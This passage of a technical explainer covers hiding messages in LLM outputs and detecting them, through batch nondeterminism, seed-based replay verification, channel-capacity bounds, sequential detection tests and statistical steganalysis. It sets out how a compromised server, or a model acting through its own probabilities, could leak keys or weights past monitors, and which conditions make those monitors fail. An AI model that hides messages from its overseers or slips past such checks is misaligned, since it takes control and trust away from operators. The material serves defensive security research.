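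*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show how the number of sums computed together can affect rounding. When there is only one sum, the kernel splits it between two parts of the processor, which calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four sums, each part takes whole sums and adds the numbers from left to right. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently.

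Expert routing can also make a model's output depend on other customers' requests. Many large models contain groups of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that some designs limit how many tokens an expert can handle at once. The other tokens in the batch can then affect the computation itself, as well as its rounding.

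One changed token usually changes nearly everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two responses to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had almost nothing in common.

A compromised server could use these variations to hide a message. If a checker accepted any of the 80 responses about Feynman, the server could choose among them and send up to log₂ 80, or 6.3, bits. If it also kept the responses at their usual frequencies, it could send less, but possibly still 3.7 bits or more, since the most common response appeared only 78 times. Either amount is small for a response of 1,000 tokens, which could carry about 1,000 bits at one bit per token. But a server that answers millions of requests a day could still leak a lot of data.

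### Making inference repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels solve the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With them, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical responses about Feynman. The sampler's random numbers must also not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler for the serving program SGLang that gives each request its own seed, so the same input and seed produce the same token at any temperature. Zhao and colleagues also tie the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, because requests change places as others finish.

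Kernels with a fixed order of addition are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. The measured slowdown depends on the software and the workload.

| Source | Measurement | Times slower |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Average over several workloads of 256 requests | 1.3 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens: 42 seconds instead of 26 | 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests: 415 tokens per second instead of 931 | 2.2 |
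| Zhao and colleagues | One token for each of 32 requests: 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4 | 4.6 |

In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 slowed down. Their own system generates tokens at full speed. For requests that need repeatable answers, it then recomputes the tokens in fixed-size groups and returns to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests never required it to go back.

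Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but always give them the same amount of work. Their system processes each prompt separately and then fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens. This reduced the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6, and total output was 15 to 324 percent higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The method suits busy servers, because most of the computation goes to dummy tokens when only one request is active. With more than 64 places in the batch, the system was slower than batch-invariant kernels.

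Even in widely used software, modes designed to make output repeatable do not always succeed. Qin and colleagues tested these modes in the serving programs SGLang and vLLM, with two kernel options each. They checked whether the models' scores for the next token stayed exactly the same when they changed the batch, split the prompt differently, reused stored results, or processed a finished response all at once instead of token by token. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups passed every test. In the fourth, an SGLang setup, the scores from processing a finished response all at once matched those from the original token-by-token run in only 3 of 384 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, all four setups failed some comparisons in every test.

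A different score doesn't always change the token, so the text would differ less often than the scores do. The comparison with a finished response matters most for a checker, which can work much faster by processing the whole response at once. Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that its results don't depend on how the server schedules requests. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's. The guarantee covers one fixed setup on a single graphics processor and doesn't yet extend to mixture-of-experts models.

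Repeatable inference removes the small numerical differences that can garble a hidden message. This is a drawback for the defender because it helps any receiver who can run the same setup.

### What greedy decoding costs in variety and quality

Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt, apart from the numerical differences described above. A user who dislikes a story or slogan has to change the prompt to get a new one. Methods that generate several answers and keep the best or most common one stop working, because all the answers are the same. Reinforcement learning also needs varied attempts, which is why LMSYS built a repeatable sampler that still makes random choices.

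The effect of deterministic decoding on quality depends on the task. It tends to make long texts repetitive, as does any very low cap on the vocabulary. Gond and colleagues write that creative work benefits from randomness, while users need the same result every time for evaluation, auditing and software testing.

A seeded sampler avoids most of these drawbacks. It can produce a different text for each seed, and a checker with the seed can still reproduce that text. Greedy decoding is simpler because the operator has no seed to draw, store or protect. It may be enough for short factual answers when the operator trusts the model but not the server running it.

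## Replaying outputs to check that the sampler was honest

A compromised server can ignore the seed it receives from the operator and choose tokens that encode a message. Replay verification detects this by recomputing the output on a trusted machine with the recorded seed and comparing the tokens. It doesn't restrict the wording of the answer, so it also works for essays, advice and conversation, which a canonical form or a short word list would spoil.

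### From the log to the alarm

In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a gateway passes requests to the server and answers back to customers. It records each prompt and output, the seed, and the exact versions of the model and software. A separate verification machine then replays a random sample of these records. Nobody outside the machine knows which ones it picks.

The machine can check the text without generating it again. Generation is slow because a model must finish each token before it can start the next. When the whole text is already known, the model can compute the probabilities for every position in a single forward pass, called prefill. The machine then applies the recorded seed to these probabilities to find the prescribed token at each position, which is the one an honest sampler would have picked.

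The machine computes each prescribed token from the words the server sent, so one difference counts as one mismatch. Suppose the server wrote "the cat sat beside" and the seed prescribes "on" instead of "beside". The machine records the mismatch and computes the next token from "the cat sat beside". If it continued from "the cat sat on", the two texts would soon have little in common. The machine then scores the mismatches, combines the scores, and alerts the operator's security team if the combined score is higher than honest servers normally produce.

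### How the seed prescribes a token

The sampler in the weather example drew one random number between 0 and 1 and picked the word whose stretch of the line contained it. The serving program vLLM and many others use a procedure called Gumbel-max sampling, which runs faster on graphics processors. A Gumbel-max sampler draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is picked with the same probability as under ordinary sampling.

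The table applies this to the four weather words, with values rounded to one decimal place. The last column shows the score the verification machine assigns if the server sends that word.

| Word | Probability | Logarithm | Random number from the seed | Total | Score if sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 1/2 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| warm | 1/4 | −1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| pleasant | 1/8 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −2.5 | 2.6 |
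| fine | 1/8 | −2.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.3 |

The seed prescribes "warm" here, even though "mild" is more probable. The score in the last column is Token-DiFR, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, defined as

(ℓ* + T × g*) − (ℓ + T × g),

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the token the server sent, g is that token's random number, and T is the temperature. The asterisks mark the same values for the prescribed token. Raw scores can replace logarithms because the two differ by the same amount for every token.

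A matching token scores zero. A score of 0.001 means that two tokens were nearly tied, so a tiny rounding difference could have reversed their order on an honest server. Rounding would hardly ever produce a score of 2.6. Karvonen and colleagues cap the score so that one extreme token can't dominate the average. A token that the top-k or top-p setting should have excluded gets the maximum score.

Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar score for samplers that draw a single number, such as those in the Hugging Face and Ollama software. Suppose the stretch for "warm" starts at 0.5. If the number is 0.499, the seed gives "mild", but an honest server might have sent "warm" because the number is so close to the boundary. If the number is 0.2, "warm" would be suspicious.

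Checking tokens against the seed is much stricter than checking whether the text looks probable. A server that uses the four-word code keeps every word at its normal frequency, but it picks words according to the message instead of the seed. Some other verification methods require the server to report compressed values from inside the model as evidence of its work. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this can't expose a dishonest sampler, because a server could write any text, run the model over it, and report genuine values for that text.

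### How often honest servers differ from the replay

Honest servers sometimes send a token other than the prescribed one because of the rounding differences described in the previous section. Karvonen and colleagues generated responses to 2,000 prompts using three models, two types of graphics processor and two serving programs. They report that more than 98 percent of tokens matched, and that there were usually only two or three candidates where tokens differed.

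In the detailed results for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, replayed outputs matched the originals almost perfectly when the server and the verification machine had the same processors and software. They matched only 97 percent of the time when the server used older processors, and 95 percent when it used a different serving program. An operator can therefore get a stricter check by matching the verification machine's processors and software to the server's.

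Many tokens match even if the server ignores the seed, because one token is much more likely than the rest at most positions. With the wrong seed, 76 percent of tokens matched for Llama 3.1 8B, 79 percent for Qwen3-8B and 85 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A server that replaces the random numbers with an encrypted message should produce similar rates, since the message acts like a different seed. That mismatch rate of 15 to 24 percent is far higher than an honest server's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 tokens were enough to tell a wrong seed from the right one almost perfectly.

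Rinberg and colleagues also tested a commercial service. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and merged the responses into a tree that branched wherever the responses differed. About 95 percent of points in the tree had only one continuation, 5 percent had two, and 0.2 percent had more. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8 percent of points had only one continuation.

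### What the operator has to trust

The check is reliable only if the log, the seed and the machine behind it are reliable. This table lists the main conditions in the March 2026 version of Rinberg and colleagues' work and how an attacker could exploit the failure of each.

| Condition | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| The verification machine runs the correct code and model | Make the machine approve every output |
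| The log contains every prompt, output and seed, and nobody can alter it | Record an honest text and send a different one |
| Every output answers a recorded request | Send extra messages that nobody checks |
| Nobody can predict or influence which outputs the machine picks | Hide messages only in the others |
| A trusted generator draws the seed, and the server can't retry until it gets one it likes | Pick a seed whose text carries the message |
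| The server has no other way to send data, such as the timing of its replies | Avoid the text altogether |
| The verification machine can't leak data | Steal the model from that machine |

The work's main text allows outside attackers to choose the seed and the sampling settings, which contradicts an appendix's assumption that no attacker can influence the seed. The guarantee depends on that assumption, because the correct output for any logged seed passes replay.

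The verification machine is easier to protect than the server. It can work slowly, run simpler code and have almost no connection to the outside, since it has to report only whether an output passed. To protect the log, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted device compute and sign a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. Other systems would keep copies of the fingerprints, so an attacker would have to break into all of them to change a record unnoticed.

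Replaying text can't reveal messages hidden in the timing of replies or in packet headers. To block such messages, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for inspectors who monitor a data center under an international agreement. The gateway acts as an active warden, resending packets at controlled times and replacing the free header fields with random values. It also fingerprints all traffic so that the data center can't later give the inspectors a false record to replay.

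### How many outputs to check, and at what cost

If a share p of outputs contains hidden messages and the operator checks k outputs at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 percent of outputs contain hidden messages, checking about 460 outputs gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the service sends a million outputs or a billion. If one output in 1,000 contains a message, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance. A single suspicious output may not be conclusive, so the operator may want more. Collecting 100 of them with 99 percent confidence takes 12,460 checks if they make up 1 percent of traffic.

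Random checks offer little protection against a short leak. A server could send a 256-bit encryption key in one reply of a few hundred tokens, and an operator who checks one reply in 100 would miss that reply 99 percent of the time. To protect a secret this small, the operator would have to check every reply before releasing it.

Prefill typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. Checking every reply therefore adds roughly 20 to 33 percent to the compute time for generating the text, plus the time to read each prompt a second time. Checking one reply in 100 adds about 0.2 to 0.33 percent. With Token-DiFR, the server does no extra computation and only needs to use a seed that the verification machine also has.

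Unlike replay, cryptographic proofs let someone confirm a computation without having the model's weights, but they take much more computing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, or more than 18 days for 2,000 tokens. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the computation. Its one recorded run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still took 13.9 hours for a single inference, nearly all of it spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic. Preparing the proof took 21 minutes, and checking it took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor.

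Replay also has to copy every detail of the sampler. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The verification machine then needs both models and a record of how each token arose. Some versions accept any proposed token that is probable enough, which would give a compromised server more tokens to choose from. Neither Karvonen's group nor Rinberg's tested replay with speculative decoding.

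### How many bits the accepted tokens can carry

A verification machine that tolerates rounding differences has to accept more than one token at some positions, and a compromised server can choose among them. Let |Aₜ| be the number of tokens the machine accepts at position t. A server that wants to pass the check can send at most

log₂ |A₁| + log₂ |A₂| + … + log₂ |Aₙ|

bits in a text of n tokens. This follows from the log₂ N rule, because the number of texts that pass is the product of the numbers of accepted tokens. A position with one accepted token adds nothing to the sum, and a position with two adds one bit.

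Rinberg and colleagues use a simplified case in which 2 percent of positions have two accepted tokens and all others have one. The average capacity is then

(0.98 × 0) + (0.02 × 1) = 0.02 bits per token,

or 20 bits in a reply of 1,000 tokens.

The tokens accepted at each position depend on the earlier tokens, so a server could search for a wording with unusually many open positions. Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit only slightly above 0.02 bits for this case, provided that the server has time to try only a limited number of wordings, the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, and the receiver doesn't have the seed.

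They intended another theorem to give a stricter limit. It applies if a trusted machine holds the seed and releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. With p as the share of open positions and q as the number of tokens accepted there, the printed limit is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂ (q − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. For p = 0.02 and q = 2, this gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token. That is 43 times the simple estimate, so the formula can't be the stricter limit they describe.

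The error seems to come from confusing random bits with wrong ones. The printed formula is correct for a receiver who reads the wrong bit 98 percent of the time. The capacity is high because that receiver could reverse every bit and be right 98 percent of the time. But when the seed determines a token, the receiver gets a random bit, which is wrong only half the time. The overall error rate is therefore half of 98 percent, or 49 percent, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token. A 256-bit key would then take almost 900,000 tokens. Releasing the random numbers one step at a time could be very effective in this simplified case, although the printed formula doesn't show it.

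### Measured limits for real models

Rinberg and colleagues used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate the real capacity for four models. At each position, they counted how many tokens the verification machine would accept. They called a rejected token "suspicious" if it was among the model's most probable tokens at that position and "dangerous" otherwise. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a server could send less than 0.5 percent of the information it could send by choosing tokens freely. If stealing a one-terabyte model took about a day without the check, it would take more than 200 days with it.

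The paper's false positive rate for this result is below 10⁻², or 1 percent, in the abstract, but 10⁻² percent, or one token in 10,000, in the list of contributions. The graphs show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is almost certainly intended. Even at that rate, about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies would contain a token that the machine wrongly flags as dangerous.

The factor of 200 assumes that, without replay, a server could choose any token in the vocabulary and so send about 17 bits per token. Such a server would write gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text would catch. A careful server that keeps the usual word frequencies is limited by the entropy of the text. Karvonen and colleagues' measurements imply an entropy of about 0.39 bits per token for the same model on different prompts. Replay leaves at most 0.5 percent of 17 bits, or about 0.09 bits per token,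 so the proven slowdown for the careful server is only four to five times. The actual slowdown may be larger, because the server might not be able to reach 0.09 bits.

The limit of 0.09 bits is also higher than the 0.02 bits in the simplified case. To avoid flagging honest tokens, the machine has to accept alternatives that rounding would only rarely produce, and a compromised server can use these at any time.

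*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) later found similar values of 0.07 to 0.12 bits per token on ordinary prompts, across six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The slowdown for Qwen3-30B was 146 times instead of more than 200. An attacker who also controls the prompts can reduce the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times, depending on the model.

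### Combining evidence from many responses

Rinberg and colleagues didn't specify how to turn the scores of many tokens into an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token, but a false alarm becomes almost certain as the text grows. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, 70,000 tokens of honest text would contain about seven false flags.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this rule on four models. They simulated a compromised server that didn't have the seed, and compared streams of 250 of its responses with streams of honest ones. The rule raised an alarm on every honest stream and on none of the attacks. It treated only tokens outside the model's most probable choices as dangerous, and honest rounding differences sometimes produced such tokens, while the hidden messages never did. When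 the server had the seed, the rule flagged 63 to 100 percent of the attacks but also at least 98 percent of the honest streams, so an alarm wasn't useful evidence of an attack in either case.

Their own test collects evidence across whole responses. A mismatch is more suspicious when the prescribed token won by a wide margin, because rounding is less likely to have reversed the order. They set seven minimum margins, starting at zero, and recorded whether each response contained a mismatch at or above each one. They used 125 honest responses to choose the margins and another 125 to estimate how often an honest server produces such mismatches, rounding these rates up to be cautious.

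The test then works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. The evidence for each margin starts at 1, and each response multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't, q is the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier responses. Suppose that q is 20 percent and λ is 2.5. A response with such a mismatch then triples the evidence, and one without it halves the evidence. For an honest server, the average factor is (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow.

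The researchers average the evidence over the seven margins and raise an alarm when the average reaches 200. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the evidence against an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. They allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that the estimated honest rates are too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

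| Model | Honest tokens that differ from the replay | Honest responses with a difference | Median responses before an alarm, server without the seed | Fastest leak tested with the seed, in bits per token | Streams caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
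| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

A server without the seed leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the test caught every such stream and raised no false alarms. A server with the seed can make its mismatches resemble those of an honest server, but it then leaks more slowly. At the lowest rates, between 0.007 and 0.010 bits per token, the test caught 5.6 percent of streams for Qwen3-32B and none for the other models.

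These results make it important to keep the seed away from any part of the server that an attacker might control, for example by running the sampler on a separate machine. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a server with the seed could send about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys, in 250 responses without raising an alarm.

Detection was hardest for the two mixture-of-experts models, which had three to four times as many mismatches under honest sampling as the other two. Small rounding differences may change which experts process a token, and so change the probabilities more than in the other models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the four models also differ in other ways.

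The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration. The operator must also calibrate the test while the server is still honest. Each set of 1,000 test streams came from resampling the same 250 responses, so the results are weak evidence of how the test would perform on a different service.

Both simulated attacks relied on a receiver who could see the probabilities of the top tokens, which some services return with the text. Withholding these probabilities would stop these receivers, but a slower code could work from the text alone. Rinberg and colleagues suggest reducing the hidden channel's capacity by having the server follow a fixed rule when several tokens are nearly tied, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. The verification machine would then have less variation to allow for.

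### Capping the total output

Replay reduces how much hidden data each token can carry, and the operator can also limit the number of tokens. A gateway can enforce a daily cap for each customer, each server or the whole service. To protect its models, Anthropic already limits the data that leaves its systems, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

The table shows how many tokens a server would need for three secrets of different sizes.

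| Secret | At 1 bit per token | At 0.1 bits | At 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 2,560 | 25,600 |
| Customer file of one megabyte | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| Model of one terabyte | 8 trillion | 80 trillion | 800 trillion |

Suppose the operator caps the service at one trillion tokens a day. Stealing the model would take at least eight days at one bit per token and 800 days at 0.01 bits per token. The delay gives the security team time to find the attacker, and after two years the stolen model may be worth much less because a better one exists.

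A cap barely protects the encryption key. At 0.01 bits per token, leaking the key takes only 25,600 tokens, or about 50 replies of 500 tokens each, which one customer could request in an afternoon. No useful service could set its cap low enough to prevent this. Operators can protect keys better by storing them away from the server that runs the model and replacing them often.

The cap also has to allow for customers' normal use, which grows with the business. At the same leak rate per token, a service that sends ten times as much text leaks ten times as fast, so the operator would need a lower capacity per token to keep the same delay.

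### Messages from the model itself

Replay can detect changes that an attacker makes to the model on the server if the verification machine has an unaltered copy. Karvonen and colleagues could use 300 tokens of output to recognize a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. If the attacker changed the model before the operator made the trusted copy, both machines have the same altered weights, so their outputs match.

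Replay also fails to detect messages that a model hides through its own probabilities. The trusted machine computes the same probabilities, so the output passes the check, whether the model hid the message on its own or because a customer's prompt asked it to.

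## What statistical tests can and cannot detect

Replay verification needs the recorded seed, but an inspector without it can still test whether a text's words follow the probabilities of an honest sampler. The success of any such test depends on how far the sender's text departs from ordinary output, which can be measured with information theory.

### Relative entropy and Cachin's bound

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a choice between two explanations. Either Alice sent cover text, which follows a distribution P_C, or she sent stego text, which follows a distribution P_S. The relative entropy between them, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

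D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

summed over all possible texts x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In the weather example, an honest sampler uses "mild", "warm", "pleasant" and "fine" with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. For a sender who uses all four equally often, the relative entropy per choice is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × −1) + (1/8 × −1) = 0.25 bits.

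This sender hides 2 bits per choice instead of 1.75, which increases the relative entropy by exactly the same 0.25 bits.

The warden can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the probability of a false alarm on a clean text and β the probability of missing a hidden message. Cachin proved that

α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D(P_C‖P_S).

The left side is the relative entropy between the warden's verdicts on clean texts and on stego texts. A verdict is a summary of the text, and summarizing can't increase relative entropy. If the warden never raises a false alarm, the bound simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−D).

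Suppose that a hidden message adds 0.001 bits of relative entropy per token. The table shows the lowest miss rates that the bound allows.

| Tokens | Total relative entropy | Lowest miss rate, no false alarms | Lowest miss rate, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 bits | 93% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 50% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 5 bits | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 bits | 0.10% | 0.09% |

These are limits on the best possible detector, and a real detector may do much worse. After 100 weather choices, the sender who uses all four words equally often accumulates 25 bits of relative entropy, so the bound allows a miss rate as low as one in 34 million. But an honest sampler can also produce any sequence of the four words, so a warden who must never accuse an innocent sender can't flag any sequence and will miss every message.

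A warden who accepts some false alarms can get closer to the limit. According to Stein's lemma, if Alice sends many independent messages and the false alarm rate stays fixed, the miss rate of the best test falls roughly as 2^(−nD), where n is the number of messages and D is the relative entropy per message. To run this test, the warden must know the distributions of both ordinary text and text with hidden messages, but a real warden rarely knows the sender's code.

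### The square-root law

A sender who can't match the cover distribution exactly can still lower the risk of detection by hiding less. Suppose the sender draws most of the weather words from the cover distribution but chooses among the four words with equal probability at a few secret positions, hiding 2 bits at each. If s is the share of altered positions, the relative entropy per choice is about 0.27 × s² bits, so halving s cuts it to about a quarter.

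If the sender alters 100 of 10,000 positions, the message has 200 bits and the total relative entropy is 0.27 bits. A warden who allows no false alarms will miss the message at least 83 percent of the time. With 40,000 positions, the sender can alter 200 and hide 400 bits at the same total relative entropy, so four times as much text hides only twice as much data. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the same ratio for images and other media, where researchers call it the square-root law.

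The law would protect large secrets far better than small ones. At the risk in this example, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 16,400 choices, while sending a one-terabyte model takes 1.6 × 10²⁵. A service that sends a trillion tokens a day would need about 44 billion years to send the model, even if every token offered such a choice.

The square-root law doesn't apply to every sender, although *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* presents it as valid for any method. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes systems that leave the cover distribution unchanged and hide nearly as many bits as the cover's entropy, so the message grows in proportion to the text. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), which studied messages hidden in noise, found square-root growth under some conditions and proportional growth under others. The law fits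 images well because nobody knows their exact distribution. It may matter less for text, because a sender with a language model can read the exact probabilities from the model. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the law on text.

### Perplexity, rank and likelihood

Most practical tests start from a token's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability. "Mild" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "warm" 2 bits, and "pleasant" and "fine" 3 bits each. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so text full of unlikely words has high perplexity. An inspector can also measure the variance of the surprisal across tokens. A third test uses each token's rank in the model's list of possible tokens, ordered from most to least probable.

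The next table compares these measures for four ways of choosing the weather words.

| How the sender chooses | Perplexity | Variance of surprisal | Share of top-ranked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling | 3.4 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Four-word code | 3.4 | 0.69 | 50% |
| All four words equally often | 4.8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| "Mild" 25% and "warm" 75% | 3.4 | 0.19 | 25% |

Perplexity detects the sender who uses all four words equally often. After about 25 choices, that sender's average surprisal is typically three standard errors above the honest value, while the variance stays the same. The sender who uses only "mild" and "warm" has normal perplexity but too little variance. The rank test detects both senders. An inspector should combine several measures, although none of them detects the four-word code.

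Unusually low perplexity can also be suspicious. Yan and colleagues describe a conflict between making stego text read well and making its statistics match those of ordinary text. Text built from the most probable words may read smoothly but have a lower perplexity than normal writing.

The likelihood ratio test divides the probability of the text under the sender's code by its probability under honest sampling. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test misses fewer messages at the same false alarm rate. If the code uses all four words equally often, each "mild" halves the ratio, each "warm" leaves it unchanged, and each "pleasant" or "fine" doubles it. A hundred choices with 25 of each word give a ratio of 2²⁵, or about 34 million to one in favor of the code.

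| Test | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | The probability of each token, and honest texts for comparison |
| Token rank | The order of the tokens at each position, and how often each rank should occur |
| Variance of surprisal | The probability of each token, and honest texts for comparison |
| Likelihood ratio | The probability of each token, and the frequencies that the sender's code produces |

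*Breaking the Generative Steganography Trilemma* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a warden who knows the model and its settings, the prompt, every token and the hiding program, but not the key. An operator who inspects its own server has most of this access but usually doesn't know the program. The operator can still use the first three tests, or calculate likelihood ratios for several known codes.

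Outsiders often have to score the text with a different model from the one that generated it, and Yan and colleagues note that perplexity depends on the model that computes it. Some researchers instead convert whole texts into lists of numbers and estimate the relative entropy between the lists for texts with and without hidden messages, assuming that the numbers follow a bell curve. A low estimate does not prove that the texts are hard to tell apart, because the conversion may discard the differences that would reveal a message.

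All these tests are better at detecting messages hidden by a compromised server than messages hidden by the model itself, because a word that the model has made probable has a low surprisal and a high rank. To catch such a model, the inspector would again need a trusted reference model.

### When the prompt or temperature is unknown

Honest text can look suspicious to an inspector who doesn't know the sampler's temperature. At temperature 2, an honest sampler would choose the four weather words with probabilities of 36.9, 26.1, 18.5 and 18.5 percent. An inspector who assumed temperature 1 would find fewer uses of "mild" and a higher perplexity than expected.

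The same uncertainty can hide a real message. A code with these frequencies would carry 1.94 bits per choice instead of 1.75. If the inspector knows that the temperature is 1, the code produces 0.062 bits of relative entropy per choice, or 62 bits over 1,000 choices. If the temperature could be 2, the word frequencies provide no evidence of the code. Estimating the temperature from the text doesn't help, because the estimate will be 2.

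An inspector who doesn't have the prompt makes larger errors, because the prompt can change the probability of every word. Suppose a customer asks for a cheerful forecast, which raises the probability of "pleasant" from 1/8 to 1/2. An inspector who scores the reply without the prompt will see "pleasant" four times as often as expected. To avoid falsely accusing this customer, the inspector has to tolerate such differences, and will then miss hidden messages that cause similar ones.

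Cachin allows for outside influences on the text, such as the news or the weather, by assuming that everyone knows them. If clean and stego texts answer the same mix of prompts, hiding the prompts from the warden can reduce the relative entropy but not increase it. An operator that already logs prompts for replay can avoid much of this problem by also logging the temperature and any cutoffs.

### Perfect and computational security

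If stego text has exactly the same distribution as cover text, a warden who sees only the text can do no better than guess, because any test flags the same share of both. A test that flags 5 percent of cover texts will also flag 5 percent of stego texts. More computing power or a classifier trained on examples cannot change this.

The proof depends on what counts as ordinary text. Cachin illustrated this with the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. The result looks just like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden among them, but a warden would not let prisoners exchange random bits in the first place. Likewise, text that matches a model's distribution may not pass as human writing, so Yan and colleagues treat measures based on a model as approximations.

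Perfect security also requires truly random message bits. A one-time pad provides them, but Alice and Bob need a new bit of key for every bit of message. Most systems instead expand a short key into many bits that only look random. These systems can be computationally secure, meaning that no practical amount of computing would reveal the message.

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn defined this kind of security for hidden messages. They imagined a warden who receives text from either an honest sampler or a hidden sender and has to guess which. A system is secure if, for every efficient program the warden could use,

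|Pr(alarm on stego text) − Pr(alarm on cover text)|

is negligible. "Negligible" means that, as the key gets longer, the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of the key's length. They proved that such systems exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.

The two kinds of security differ in what a warden with unlimited computing power could do. With a 128-bit key, that warden could try every key and see whether one gives a readable message. A computer testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Trying every key doesn't help against a one-time pad, because each possible message of the right length appears under some key.

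Relative entropy can be a misleading measure of computational security. For any given message, 128-bit keys can produce at most 2¹²⁸ texts, while an honest sampler can produce vastly more. The relative entropy is then infinite, so Cachin's bound sets no lower limit on the miss rate, even though no practical test can tell the texts apart.

Many theoretical schemes rely on rejection sampling, according to *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024). In a simple version, a secret function labels every word 0 or 1. The sender draws a word from the model and sends it if its label matches the next message bit. Otherwise, the sender draws once more and sends the second word regardless of its label. If the two labels are equally likely, the word sent carries the right bit three-quarters of the time, and an error-correcting code can fix the rest. If the message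 bits are random, each word is exactly as likely to appear as under ordinary sampling.

This method works poorly where one word is almost certain, because both draws usually give the same word. Skipping such positions can leave traces. Lantern's summary of the 2021 paper on Meteor, a later scheme, reports that one such fix reduced failures to between 0 and 10 percent but visibly changed the probabilities of the selected tokens. A warden with the same model could detect the change.

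### Hiding as much as possible without a trace

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues worked out in 2023 how much a perfectly secure sender can hide. Their method uses a coupling, a table that pairs messages with texts. Each row adds up to the probability of a message, and each column adds up to the probability of a text. This table pairs one random bit with the four weather words:

| Message | "Mild" | "Warm" | "Pleasant" | "Fine" | Total |
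|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
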